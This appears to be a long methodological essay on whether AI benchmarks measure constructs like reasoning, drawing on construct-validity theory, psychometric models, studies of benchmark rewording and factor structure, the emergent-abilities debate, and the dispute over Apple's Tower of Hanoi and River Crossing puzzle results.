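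Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how models' abilities group together. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with those on knowledge benchmarks as with those on other reasoning benchmarks.

They also looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest, first assuming that one ability lay behind both benchmarks and then assuming two. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming two abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 on average when the pair was a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. So by this measure the reasoning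 benchmarks were no closer to each other than to the knowledge benchmarks. The method can detect a difference where there is one, since the improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they refuse harmless ones.

This is weaker evidence than the recall theorist might think for the claim that "reasoning" benchmarks mostly test what a model knows. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large models tend to do better at everything. If a psychologist tested a group ranging from six-year-olds to adults, vocabulary and reasoning scores would also rise together, whether or not they measured the same ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. But they do show that an evaluator can't simply use existing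 benchmarks and expect them to separate reasoning from knowledge, as a network like CHC would require.

How a benchmark is scored can also matter more than what it tests. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Two evaluators who agree on what reasoning is could still disagree about a model because one used multiple choice and the other had a language model grade free answers.

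### Whether rivals with different networks share a construct

Freiesleben says that researchers who rely on different networks for reasoning have different conceptions of reasoning. Taken strictly, this would mean the reasoning theorist and the recall theorist have never disagreed about whether the model can reason, because they were asking different questions.

It would also mean that nobody could learn anything new about reasoning, because each new law would change what "reasoning" means. Cronbach and Meehl avoid this by requiring only that the network be "substantially the same". They describe learning about a construct as adding to its network, and they accept that the early versions are vague. They say psychologists will know exactly what anxiety is when they know all the laws that involve it. If so, evaluators can't fully specify a construct before they start testing. They need enough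 agreement to begin, and can refine the construct as they get results.

People began measuring temperature before scientists agreed on what heat was. They first knew that some things feel hotter than others, and they kept the mercury thermometer partly because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists later explained why it worked. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch. If scientists had refused to accept any readings until they agreed on what heat was, they would have lacked the evidence that helped them find out.

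How much the networks must overlap depends on where they differ. If both evaluators expect a model that reasons to do well on new questions, and disagree only about whether recall is enough for the old ones, they can test the model on new questions. It's harder if the recall theorist defines "reasoning" to require success on unfamiliar problems and the reasoning theorist doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to split a concept in such cases. The evaluators could test "solves familiar kinds of problem step by step" and "solves unfamiliar kinds of problem" separately, and agree on both results while still disagreeing about which to call "reasoning".

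An evaluator could abuse this freedom by adding a requirement, such as a good working memory, after the model does well on unfamiliar problems. Cronbach and Meehl would say this redefines the construct, and that the evaluator must gather fresh data before claiming support for the new version.

Sometimes no amount of data from the tests themselves will decide between two networks. The Stanford chapter describes a case with four tests, for which the following figures are invented. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.64, as do tests 3 and 4, and every other pair correlates at 0.32. One theorist thinks there are two abilities, which correlate with each other at 0.5 and at 0.8 with their own tests:

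same pair: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

different pairs: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32

Another thinks that one general ability accounts for 0.32 of the variation in every test, and that each pair also has a special skill of its own, unrelated to anything else, which accounts for another 0.32:

same pair: 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64

different pairs: 0.32

Both theories fit the correlations exactly, and testing more models would not show which is right. The theorists share all the correlations but disagree about whether general ability exists. They would need another kind of evidence, such as whether training a model on one pair of tests improves its results on the other pair.

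### How far practice falls short

Few benchmark designers have closely followed any account of validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024, so their review doesn't cover newer benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3. They began with 46,114 papers, which a keyword search cut to 2,189 and a language model cut to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445, recording how each defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

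Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, which suggests that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

A contested definition can still be useful if it is clear. The recall theorist can work with a clear definition they reject, because they can see which claims it supports. Unclear or missing definitions are a bigger problem, and the press release describes about half of the benchmarks as measuring abstract ideas "without clearly defining" them. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for bias often ranked models differently, but they couldn't tell whether some of the tests were bad or the designers had different things in mind, because so many designers had not said precisely what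 they meant.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If the hundred questions are a random sample, a score of 90 has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a model that scores 86 may be just as good. Even evaluators with the same theory could therefore disagree about a difference that is due to chance.

Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, particularly for judgements such as whether a definition is contested.

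When a capability has no accepted definition, Bean and colleagues suggest that designers say what it is not. Their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. Both our evaluators could already accept that, and it would give them a shared reason to write new questions. This requires much less agreement than a network does.

AI evaluators who adopt the network account would be borrowing it from psychologists, who often fall short of its standard too. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

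### Matching the evidence to the claim

Evaluators may not need to agree on a construct for every claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim somebody wants to make and ask what evidence it needs. They distinguish a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, from a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions.

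Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider increasingly ambitious claims and judge each by the evidence in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Main evidence needed | What the GPQA paper provides |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer questions of this kind | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds in other settings | Experts wrote the questions, but there is no comparison with other science tests |
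| The model can answer science questions in general | GPQA scores predict results on other science exams | Human experts' scores for comparison, but no test of prediction |
| The model can diagnose patients | Either scores that predict diagnoses, or an established link between scientific and medical reasoning | Neither |
| The model can reason in general | All of these kinds of evidence, plus agreement with other reasoning tests and a clear difference from tests of memory | No comparison with other reasoning tests, and only a partial attempt to separate reasoning from knowledge |

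The two evaluators could accept the first claim without any theory of reasoning, and could test the second by giving models real exams. They would need to agree on a construct for the fourth claim, and for the third if nobody had compared scores with actual diagnoses. This is a more reasonable demand than requiring agreement on the construct before any score counts as evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues say that the ambitious claims require an explicit network for AI capabilities, and that nobody has built one.

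### Comparing predictions instead

Some people would do without constructs and judge benchmarks by their usefulness. The history of AI supports this view. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, early AI researchers promised far more than they delivered. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, responded to years of disappointment by adopting the Common Task Framework. Under this framework, DARPA gave researchers narrow problems with public data and scored their systems on examples it had held back. Officials could see which system made fewer errors without deciding what intelligence was.

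The same approach has worked in science. Since 1994, teams have competed to predict the shapes of proteins in a challenge called CASP, and two researchers behind the most successful system shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Nobody had to agree on what it would mean for a program to understand proteins, because laboratories could determine the shapes independently.

Salaudeen and colleagues draw on a similar argument by the educational researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores in college algebra, people can use them to make that prediction even if they disagree about whether either test measures reasoning. Our two evaluators could likewise each forecast how often the model will make mistakes in the law firm's work, then compare their forecasts with the actual error rate.

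Jo and Wilson allow that performance in use may be the final standard, but they want even quick engineering tests to come with a stated theory, partly because others may reuse the scores for other purposes. The EU's AI Act, for example, includes benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. A regulator who relies on a test that developers designed to compare versions of their software needs to know what the test doesn't measure.

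Jo and Wilson's reply shows why evaluators should state their assumptions, but not why rivals must agree on them. A more direct difficulty is that evaluators may also disagree about which outcome to predict. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. The test, which involves counting dots in a drawing, may be no worse a guide to rigidity than straightening a blotter. Similarly, Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale won acceptance partly because its results agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but by 1955, if a pupil scored high and the teacher's opinion was low, psychologists would usually trust the test.

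AI evaluators face the same choice. Some check benchmarks against Chatbot Arena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. The Stanford chapter asks whether those votes measure a model's quality well, and an evaluator who thinks voters reward confident, friendly answers will say they don't.

The disagreement doesn't always come back, though. It didn't in CASP, because rival teams accepted the laboratories' measurements. It probably would if the law firm asked its partners to grade the model's memos for "sound legal reasoning", since the recall theorist and the reasoning theorist would grade the same memo differently. The firm could instead count citations to cases that don't exist, and both evaluators would accept the count. The recall theorist might still object that this is the wrong thing to predict, because a model that cites only real cases can still give terrible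 advice about a dispute unlike any of them.

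## How much the result changes when the same answers are analysed under rival theories

Evaluators who disagree about what reasoning is, or about which outcome to predict, can still analyse the same answers under each theory and compare the conclusions. If every analysis ranks the same model first, a law firm that only wants the best model can ignore the dispute. But the firm has to consider which theory is right if a model has an ability under one analysis but not another.

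### Going back to an earlier stage of the data

Scientists use theory to collect and process nearly all their data, so Boyd (2018), in *Evidence Enriched*, asks what scientific theories must agree with. Her answer is an *enriched line of evidence*, the whole sequence of results from the first records to the final figure, kept with information about how researchers produced each one. That information includes where and when they collected the data, and their instruments, corrections and assumptions. A scientist who rejects an assumption can go back to the last stage before it was used and process the data again from there.

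Chinese astronomers of past centuries sorted new objects in the sky into "guest stars", "bushy stars" and "broom stars", and none of these categories matches the modern idea of a supernova. More than 20 of the recorded guest stars moved, so they were probably comets. But historians used the original descriptions to work out that one supernova stopped being visible on 6 April 1056, and astronomers can use that date to test their models of how supernovae develop.

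Boyd calls a result *well-adapted* to a theory if scientists can fairly use it to test that theory. Each assumption behind the result must either be compatible with the theory or be replaceable by a compatible one without changing the verdict. The Michelson–Morley experiment meets this standard even though Michelson analysed his apparatus as if light travelled in simple single rays, which was formally inconsistent with the theory he was testing. The effect he was looking for depended on the square of the ratio of the earth's speed to the speed of light, about one part in 100 million. Consistent assumptions would have added a correction that depended on the fourth power of that ratio, roughly 100 million times smaller again. His apparatus could not have detected this correction, so the verdict would have been the same.

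Scientists can also process the same data differently for rival theories. Astronomers use measurements of how galaxies rotate to test whether dark matter consists of particles, and they reprocess the same measurements to test whether the law of gravity needs changing. Boyd adds that results that conflict as bare numbers may not conflict once their assumptions are attached. For example, Edwin Hubble estimated the universe's rate of expansion at about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and a modern satellite gives about 68. Boyd's position resembles the view that evidence statements should name their theory, but an enriched record also includes the data someone would need to replace an assumption they reject.

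Our two evaluators could both work from such a record. Suppose a search of the training data finds close matches for 60 of the 100 questions, and the model answered 58 of those and 32 of the other 40 correctly. The reasoning theorist counts all the questions and reports 90%. The recall theorist counts only the 40 without a match and reports 80%. A competing model that answered all 60 matched questions and 31 of the others correctly would score 91% by the first method and 77.5% by the second. The reasoning theorist would then prefer the competing model and the recall theorist the original, but each could reproduce the other's figures and see which answers cause the disagreement.

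### Four theories applied to seven models

Jo and Wilson, who designed the Evaluation Card, ran an experiment of this kind. They tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Four of the eight tasks were elementary word puzzles, such as deciding which of two words comes first alphabetically. The other four came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier models had done badly. These involved judging what caused an event, recommending a film, spotting invalid arguments and detecting sarcasm. They drew 20 rewordings of each question at random and averaged the model's success over 20 attempts.

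They then analysed the answers under four theories of capability, which they adapted from research on human testing.

| Theory | Result on question i |
|---|---|
| Classical test theory | φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ |
| Item response theory | φᵢ = σ(θ − bᵢ) + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | φᵢ = f(α, Qᵢ) + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ |
| Bayesian network skill model | φᵢ = P(φᵢ = 1, given S and the graph) + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ |

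In each formula, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording average to zero over all natural ways of asking a question. Without that assumption, nobody could tell a model that lacked the ability from one that did badly because of the phrasing.

The theories differ in the remaining term. In classical test theory, θᵢ is the model's true rate of success on question i, and the model's capability is the average of these rates over all questions. This is the ordinary percentage score, and every question counts equally.

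Item response theory assigns the model a single ability θ and each question a difficulty bᵢ. The probability that the model answers question i correctly is σ(θ − bᵢ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This probability is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and 0.73 when ability is one unit higher. The version that Jo and Wilson fitted also gives each question a *discrimination*, which describes how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose two models answer the same two questions, and each gets a different one right. Both score 50%, but the model that solved the more discriminating question receives the higher ability estimate.

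A cognitive diagnostic model replaces the single ability with a list of skills, α, and Qᵢ records which skills question i requires. For example, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. In the version Jo and Wilson chose, an AI model needs every required skill to do well on a question, apart from lucky guesses. A Bayesian network skill model also has a set of skills, S, and adds a graph of how they depend on each other, so evidence about one skill can change the estimate of another.

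Plain averages and item response theory generally gave consistent rankings. Item response theory also distinguished between some models that the averages could not, and did so with fewer questions. But equal accuracy did not always lead to equal ability estimates. One Qwen model was as accurate at sorting words into categories as at detecting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

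Jo and Wilson estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a "hard" question is one that these models tended to miss. The recall theorist could point out that models may miss a question because they have seen nothing like it. A model that answered such a question correctly would receive a higher ability estimate whether it had reasoned or had seen the answer before. Our two evaluators could therefore accept all the ability estimates and still disagree about whether the models reasoned or recalled.

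The two skill models disagreed more seriously. The Bayesian network gave the AI models markedly higher scores for social reasoning than the cognitive diagnostic model did. The difference comes from the film task, which asks, for example, which of four films is most like *Batman*, *The Mask*, *The Fugitive* and *Pretty Woman*. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only poor social reasoning could explain bad recommendations. The Bayesian network included another skill, knowledge of the world, which affected both this task and the one about causes. The AI models did badly on both tasks and better on sarcasm, so this analysis attributed more of their errors to a lack of knowledge.

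An example with invented figures shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model with every skill a question needs has a 0.9 chance of getting it right, and a model missing one or more of them has a 0.25 chance. We start with a probability of 0.5 that a model has social reasoning. It then gets a film question wrong. The probability falls to 0.12 if film questions need only social reasoning, but only to 0.36 if they also need knowledge of films, which the model has a 0.5 chance of having.

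The answers alone may not show which analysis is better, but an evaluator could retest the models with a short description of each film added to the questions. If the scores then rose sharply, the models had probably lacked knowledge of the films.

Jo and Wilson present the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that such disagreements can arise from the choice of a single extra skill, which the researchers add to the graph themselves. The experiment covers only seven small models on eight simple tasks, so it cannot show how often the disagreements arise.

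### Rankings and scores when the wording changes

All four of Jo and Wilson's theories share the assumption about wording, and wording had a large effect in their experiment. Average scores on the original questions differed from scores on the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On the task about causes, two pairs of models swapped ranks. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were roughly 0 to 8 points on the film task and somewhat larger on GPQA. Averaging over more rewordings reduces random scatter, but it can't remove bias in how they were chosen.

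Larger studies suggest that rewording questions usually affects scores more than rankings. Paul (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, argues that ranking models requires only a reliable test, while a claim about capability requires evidence from beyond the benchmark. Paul predicts that rankings will survive if a new version of a test keeps the old structure, and that scores will collapse if the structure changes. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, rankings within a cohort of models agreed at above 0.9 on Kendall's τ, which means that, if there are no ties, more than 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rankings of 34 models on six benchmarks stayed fairly stable while scores fell significantly.

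The stability of model rankings depends on the task. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on reworded versions of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average but hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation τ = 0.98). Rankings were less stable on SQuAD, in which models find answers in Wikipedia passages, and on AMEGA, which consists of clinical cases. When the researchers changed only the sentence structure, τ was 0.87 on both, and one model rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD.

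Kostić and colleagues suggest that models rely more on surface wording than on an abstract understanding of language. That conclusion depends on the reworded questions meaning the same as the originals. In one example, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the rewording changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". But "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student might also hesitate over the new version. The recall theorist could treat a wrong answer as a sign of memorised phrases, while the reasoning theorist could reply that the rewording made the question worse.

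A few faulty questions can also change a ranking. *FormInv* (2026) describes an audit of a mathematics benchmark that found four incorrect paraphrases among 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. In an example from Jo and Wilson's paper, "beer" becomes "bear" in a question about which word rhymes with "declare". Unless this is a misprint, the reworded question has two right answers, "bear" and the original answer, "wear".

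Paul's evidence about changes of structure is more mixed. Scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, to 77.8% on a harder successor, but the ranking stayed the same. Scores also fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, but these two benchmarks differ in scoring as well as in the kind of puzzle. Newer models have since made up much of the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

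### One general ability or several

Researchers can also compare theories of how abilities fit together. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six possible structures using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The answers came from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The table shows how badly each structure fits the data (RMSEA, where lower is better) and how well it predicts answers the researchers held back (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

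| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Separate abilities with a common cause | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Separate abilities that correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability, plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability, plus correlated ones for each benchmark | 0.04 | 0.77 |

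The most flexible structure, in the last row, fits best but predicts badly, probably because it fits chance features of the sample. Hardy and colleagues prefer a structure with a general ability plus an unrelated ability for each benchmark. But the figures for a structure with separate abilities and a common cause are almost as good, so someone who favours that theory has little reason to give it up. The researchers also shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" was a random mixture, and the flexible structures still fitted well. Evaluators should therefore be wary of treating a good fit as proof that the benchmarks measure the abilities in their names.

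When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by estimated general ability instead of by leaderboard score, the overall order was similar (Kendall's τ = 0.66), with about 83% of pairs in the same order. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1%, a group of about 40, was still in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Many entries are variants of the same few base models, so small differences may have decided the top places. A buyer could use either ranking to tell a good model from a poor one, but the two would often disagree about which model is best.

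Even what counts as noise depends on the question. Who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. Hardy and colleagues point out that this variation between submitters is a nuisance when comparing architectures but useful when comparing training methods.

Kearns used the same leaderboard and came to doubt that the general ability exists. He studied 4,395 AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one of the six benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' study, and compared two existing approaches with his own. *Latent-factor models*, from psychology, explain scores by a few hidden abilities. *Scaling-law models*, from computer science, predict an AI model's performance from its size or from a summary of its other scores. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two. In it, size influences the hidden abilities, which influence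 the scores, with some measurement error.

With a standard latent-factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks, and it rose with model size. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He interprets them as separate abilities that appear at different model sizes. The earliest to appear matters most for simple tasks such as counting objects. Another matters for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and a third, mostly present in the largest models, helps track objects as people swap them. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the standard model was an illusion that stood in for model size.

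His results support that conclusion less strongly than he suggests. Unlike the standard model, his included size, but it also transformed the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a gain near 50% means less than an equal gain near 100%. When he transformed the scores but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation alone therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Scores on different tasks were also still correlated after he removed the effect of size, though the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

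Adding size to the analysis, as Kearns did, improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the fit itself slightly worse. When he withheld one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it, his model had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the scaling-law approach based on other scores. A difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). Predictions from size alone had a much larger average error of 3.56, so the abilities are more than size.

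Hardy and colleagues agree that general ability is closely related to size, but they regard it as real. The disagreement is partly about causes. A bigger engine can make a car both accelerate faster and climb better, and an engineer who measures the car's general "power" is still measuring something real. A researcher who wants to know what distinguishes two models of the same size has more reason to remove the effect of size first than a buyer, who wants to know how able a model is, whatever the cause.

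The two studies can both be right about BIG-Bench Hard, although they seem to disagree. Kearns found that several abilities behind the benchmark grew with model size, but he had no other benchmarks to compare, so he could not separate general ability from ability specific to this one. Hardy and colleagues first assigned to general ability whatever BIG-Bench Hard shared with the other five benchmarks, and found that the remaining, specific ability did not grow with size.

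### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

The choice of measurement scale had already caused a well-known dispute. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On tasks such as arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. This suggested that developers might be unable to predict what their next model could do.

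In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the method of marking. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the other digits. The chance that the whole answer is correct is then p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, p⁵ rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. The same answers therefore show steady progress if each correct digit earns credit, but a sudden jump if only perfect answers count.

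When Schaeffer and his co-authors re-marked GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the changes each answer needed to become correct, the improvement with model size looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard comes, appeared under just two marking methods, neither of which gave partial credit. With more test questions, they found that smaller models did slightly better than chance instead of failing completely.

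Later work found that marking doesn't explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On some benchmarks, models scored no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then improved, even under measures that gave partial credit. In the same year, Schaeffer and others found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because a model's choice depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong option as well as the right one.

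Both sides of the original dispute could accept the same answers and the same two curves. Which curve they use should depend on what they want to know. An accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct, so the jump matters for that purpose. A developer who wants early warning of an ability should watch the smoother measure.

### What a later analyst can recover

Schaeffer and his co-authors could re-mark the arithmetic only because they had the answers themselves, not just the percentages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) builds on this point to argue that evaluators should publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and the mark, since they routinely discard this evidence once they have calculated the average.

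The paper's repository, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Each record stores the original question separately from the text the model received, and includes the model's settings. Coverage varies from 11 models on some datasets to 252 on others. Some older projects, including the Open LLM Leaderboard, also released answers to individual questions, but in formats that were hard to combine.

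Every Eval Ever, which began in February 2026 (EvalEval Coalition, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*), collects results from many sources in a common format. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, a record describes who produced the result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. The model's answers to individual questions are optional, as are other fields. This brings in results that a stricter format would exclude, but also records that nobody can reanalyse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project from Jo and Wilson's card, brought together 101,843 results on 635 benchmarks and found systematic gaps in what evaluators report.

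Some gaps are deliberate. Benchmark designers often keep questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking the questions or sorting them by a new theory. A group with access could run the new analysis and publish only the results, though outsiders would have to trust the group. Companies may also hide a model's full reasoning, so a sceptic who has all the final answers still can't see how the model reached them. If a company withdraws a model that it never released for download, outsiders can't ask it new questions. They can reanalyse its old answers, but they can't test the explanation their analysis suggests by, for example, adding descriptions to the film questions.

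The hardest gaps to repair are those that nobody noticed at the time. Boyd describes a particle physics experiment that eventually discovered weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction that does not produce a particle called a muon. Physicists had assumed that such interactions did not exist, and the original design would have recorded only events with a muon. They noticed the problem in time and changed the design. If they had not, no later analysis could have found neutral currents in the data. But a full description of the equipment would have shown that the experiment could not detect neutral currents, so nobody could have fairly used the result as evidence against them.

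The Open LLM Leaderboard has a similar limitation. On the tasks that Kearns studied, the software took whichever option the model rated most probable as its answer, so every model always answered. Evaluators who think a capable model should know when to decline will find no refusals in those records, but they can learn from the software's description that this doesn't show that the models were confident.

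Even a complete record of a model's answers leaves out its training data, which the recall theorist most wants to see. OpenEval's creators hope people will report questions that have leaked into that data, but such reports would help only with the leaks that somebody detects.

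## Whether rivals can agree on what a test shows, before or after the result

A full record lets each side of a dispute redo the other's analysis, but they may still disagree about what the test showed. They can argue about it after seeing the result, or they can decide before the test what each possible result would mean. A 2025 dispute over some puzzles shows how close people can come to agreement when they haven't decided this beforehand.

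### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested "large reasoning models", which write a long passage of working before they answer. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 one. This suggests that some of the older questions had got into the training data.

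They chose four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, the player makes the red and blue checkers on a line change places, and in Blocks World the player restacks blocks.

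The team mainly compared reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek models. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, or word fragments. A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

The ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on larger ones, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The reasoning models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, though they had plenty of tokens left. Telling them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

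### Corrections that both sides accepted

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. It points out that six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three. The Apple team had given models these impossible puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They write that the puzzle changes character at six pairs, because it then requires a boat that holds four, but they don't describe the larger puzzles as impossible. Still, they no longer count the results from those puzzles, which is what matters for the shared record.

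Lawsen also had a mistake to correct. The original comment argued that models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to fit. It assumed that a model would write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Other people pointed out that models do not do this. They write the list once, at about 10 tokens a move:

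8 disks: 255 × 10 ≈ 2,600 tokens

12 disks: 4,095 × 10 ≈ 41,000 tokens

13 disks: 8,191 × 10 ≈ 82,000 tokens

The answer fits within the token limit for puzzles with up to 12 disks, and Lawsen now accepts that most models failed well before they reached that limit. The Apple team dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Each side therefore gave up a claim without having to define reasoning. They had not agreed on any rules beforehand, but anyone could check the mistakes with arithmetic or a known theorem. Other researchers then built the corrections into their own tests. For example, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and stops at eight disks.

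### Points that a new run could settle

Models still failed at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggested that they were cutting their answers short. Someone who repeated the test had seen a model write that the pattern continues but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

This can't explain every failure. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in eight-disk attempts typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and breaking a rule at that point is different from stopping there. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a small model, Qwen3-4B, with seven disks. The model makes 22 legal moves, tries to put disk 5 on disk 3, and continues. At move 63 it reports that the puzzle is solved, although the solution takes 127 moves.

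A better test is to ask for fewer moves at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro give only the next few moves, then showed it the new position and asked again. They tried three to ten disks, ten times each, and the model still failed consistently from about eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule. Lack of room for a long answer therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, at least for this model. But the experiment changed more than the length of the answer, because a model that starts from the middle of the puzzle has to work out where it is and can't just continue a routine.

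Another suggestion was that small errors add up and make a steady ability look like a collapse, as in the dispute over emergent abilities. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake on each move, whatever the size of the puzzle, would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of nine-disk puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues answered a version of this by running DeepSeek-R1 at "temperature zero", where a model always picks its most probable next token. It still failed at eight disks. With the usual randomness it had done slightly better, solving 18% at eight disks and failing at nine. This shows that random choices between tokens didn't cause the collapse. It doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model can make one mistake in a hundred moves without randomness. Their finding that models sometimes went wrong sooner with 12 disks than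 with 10 is better evidence against a constant error rate.

The Apple team had defended their remaining River Crossing results by pointing out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also reran this puzzle, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty at that size. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat that holds three. So the failure at three pairs applied to the models Apple tested, but not to reasoning models in general.

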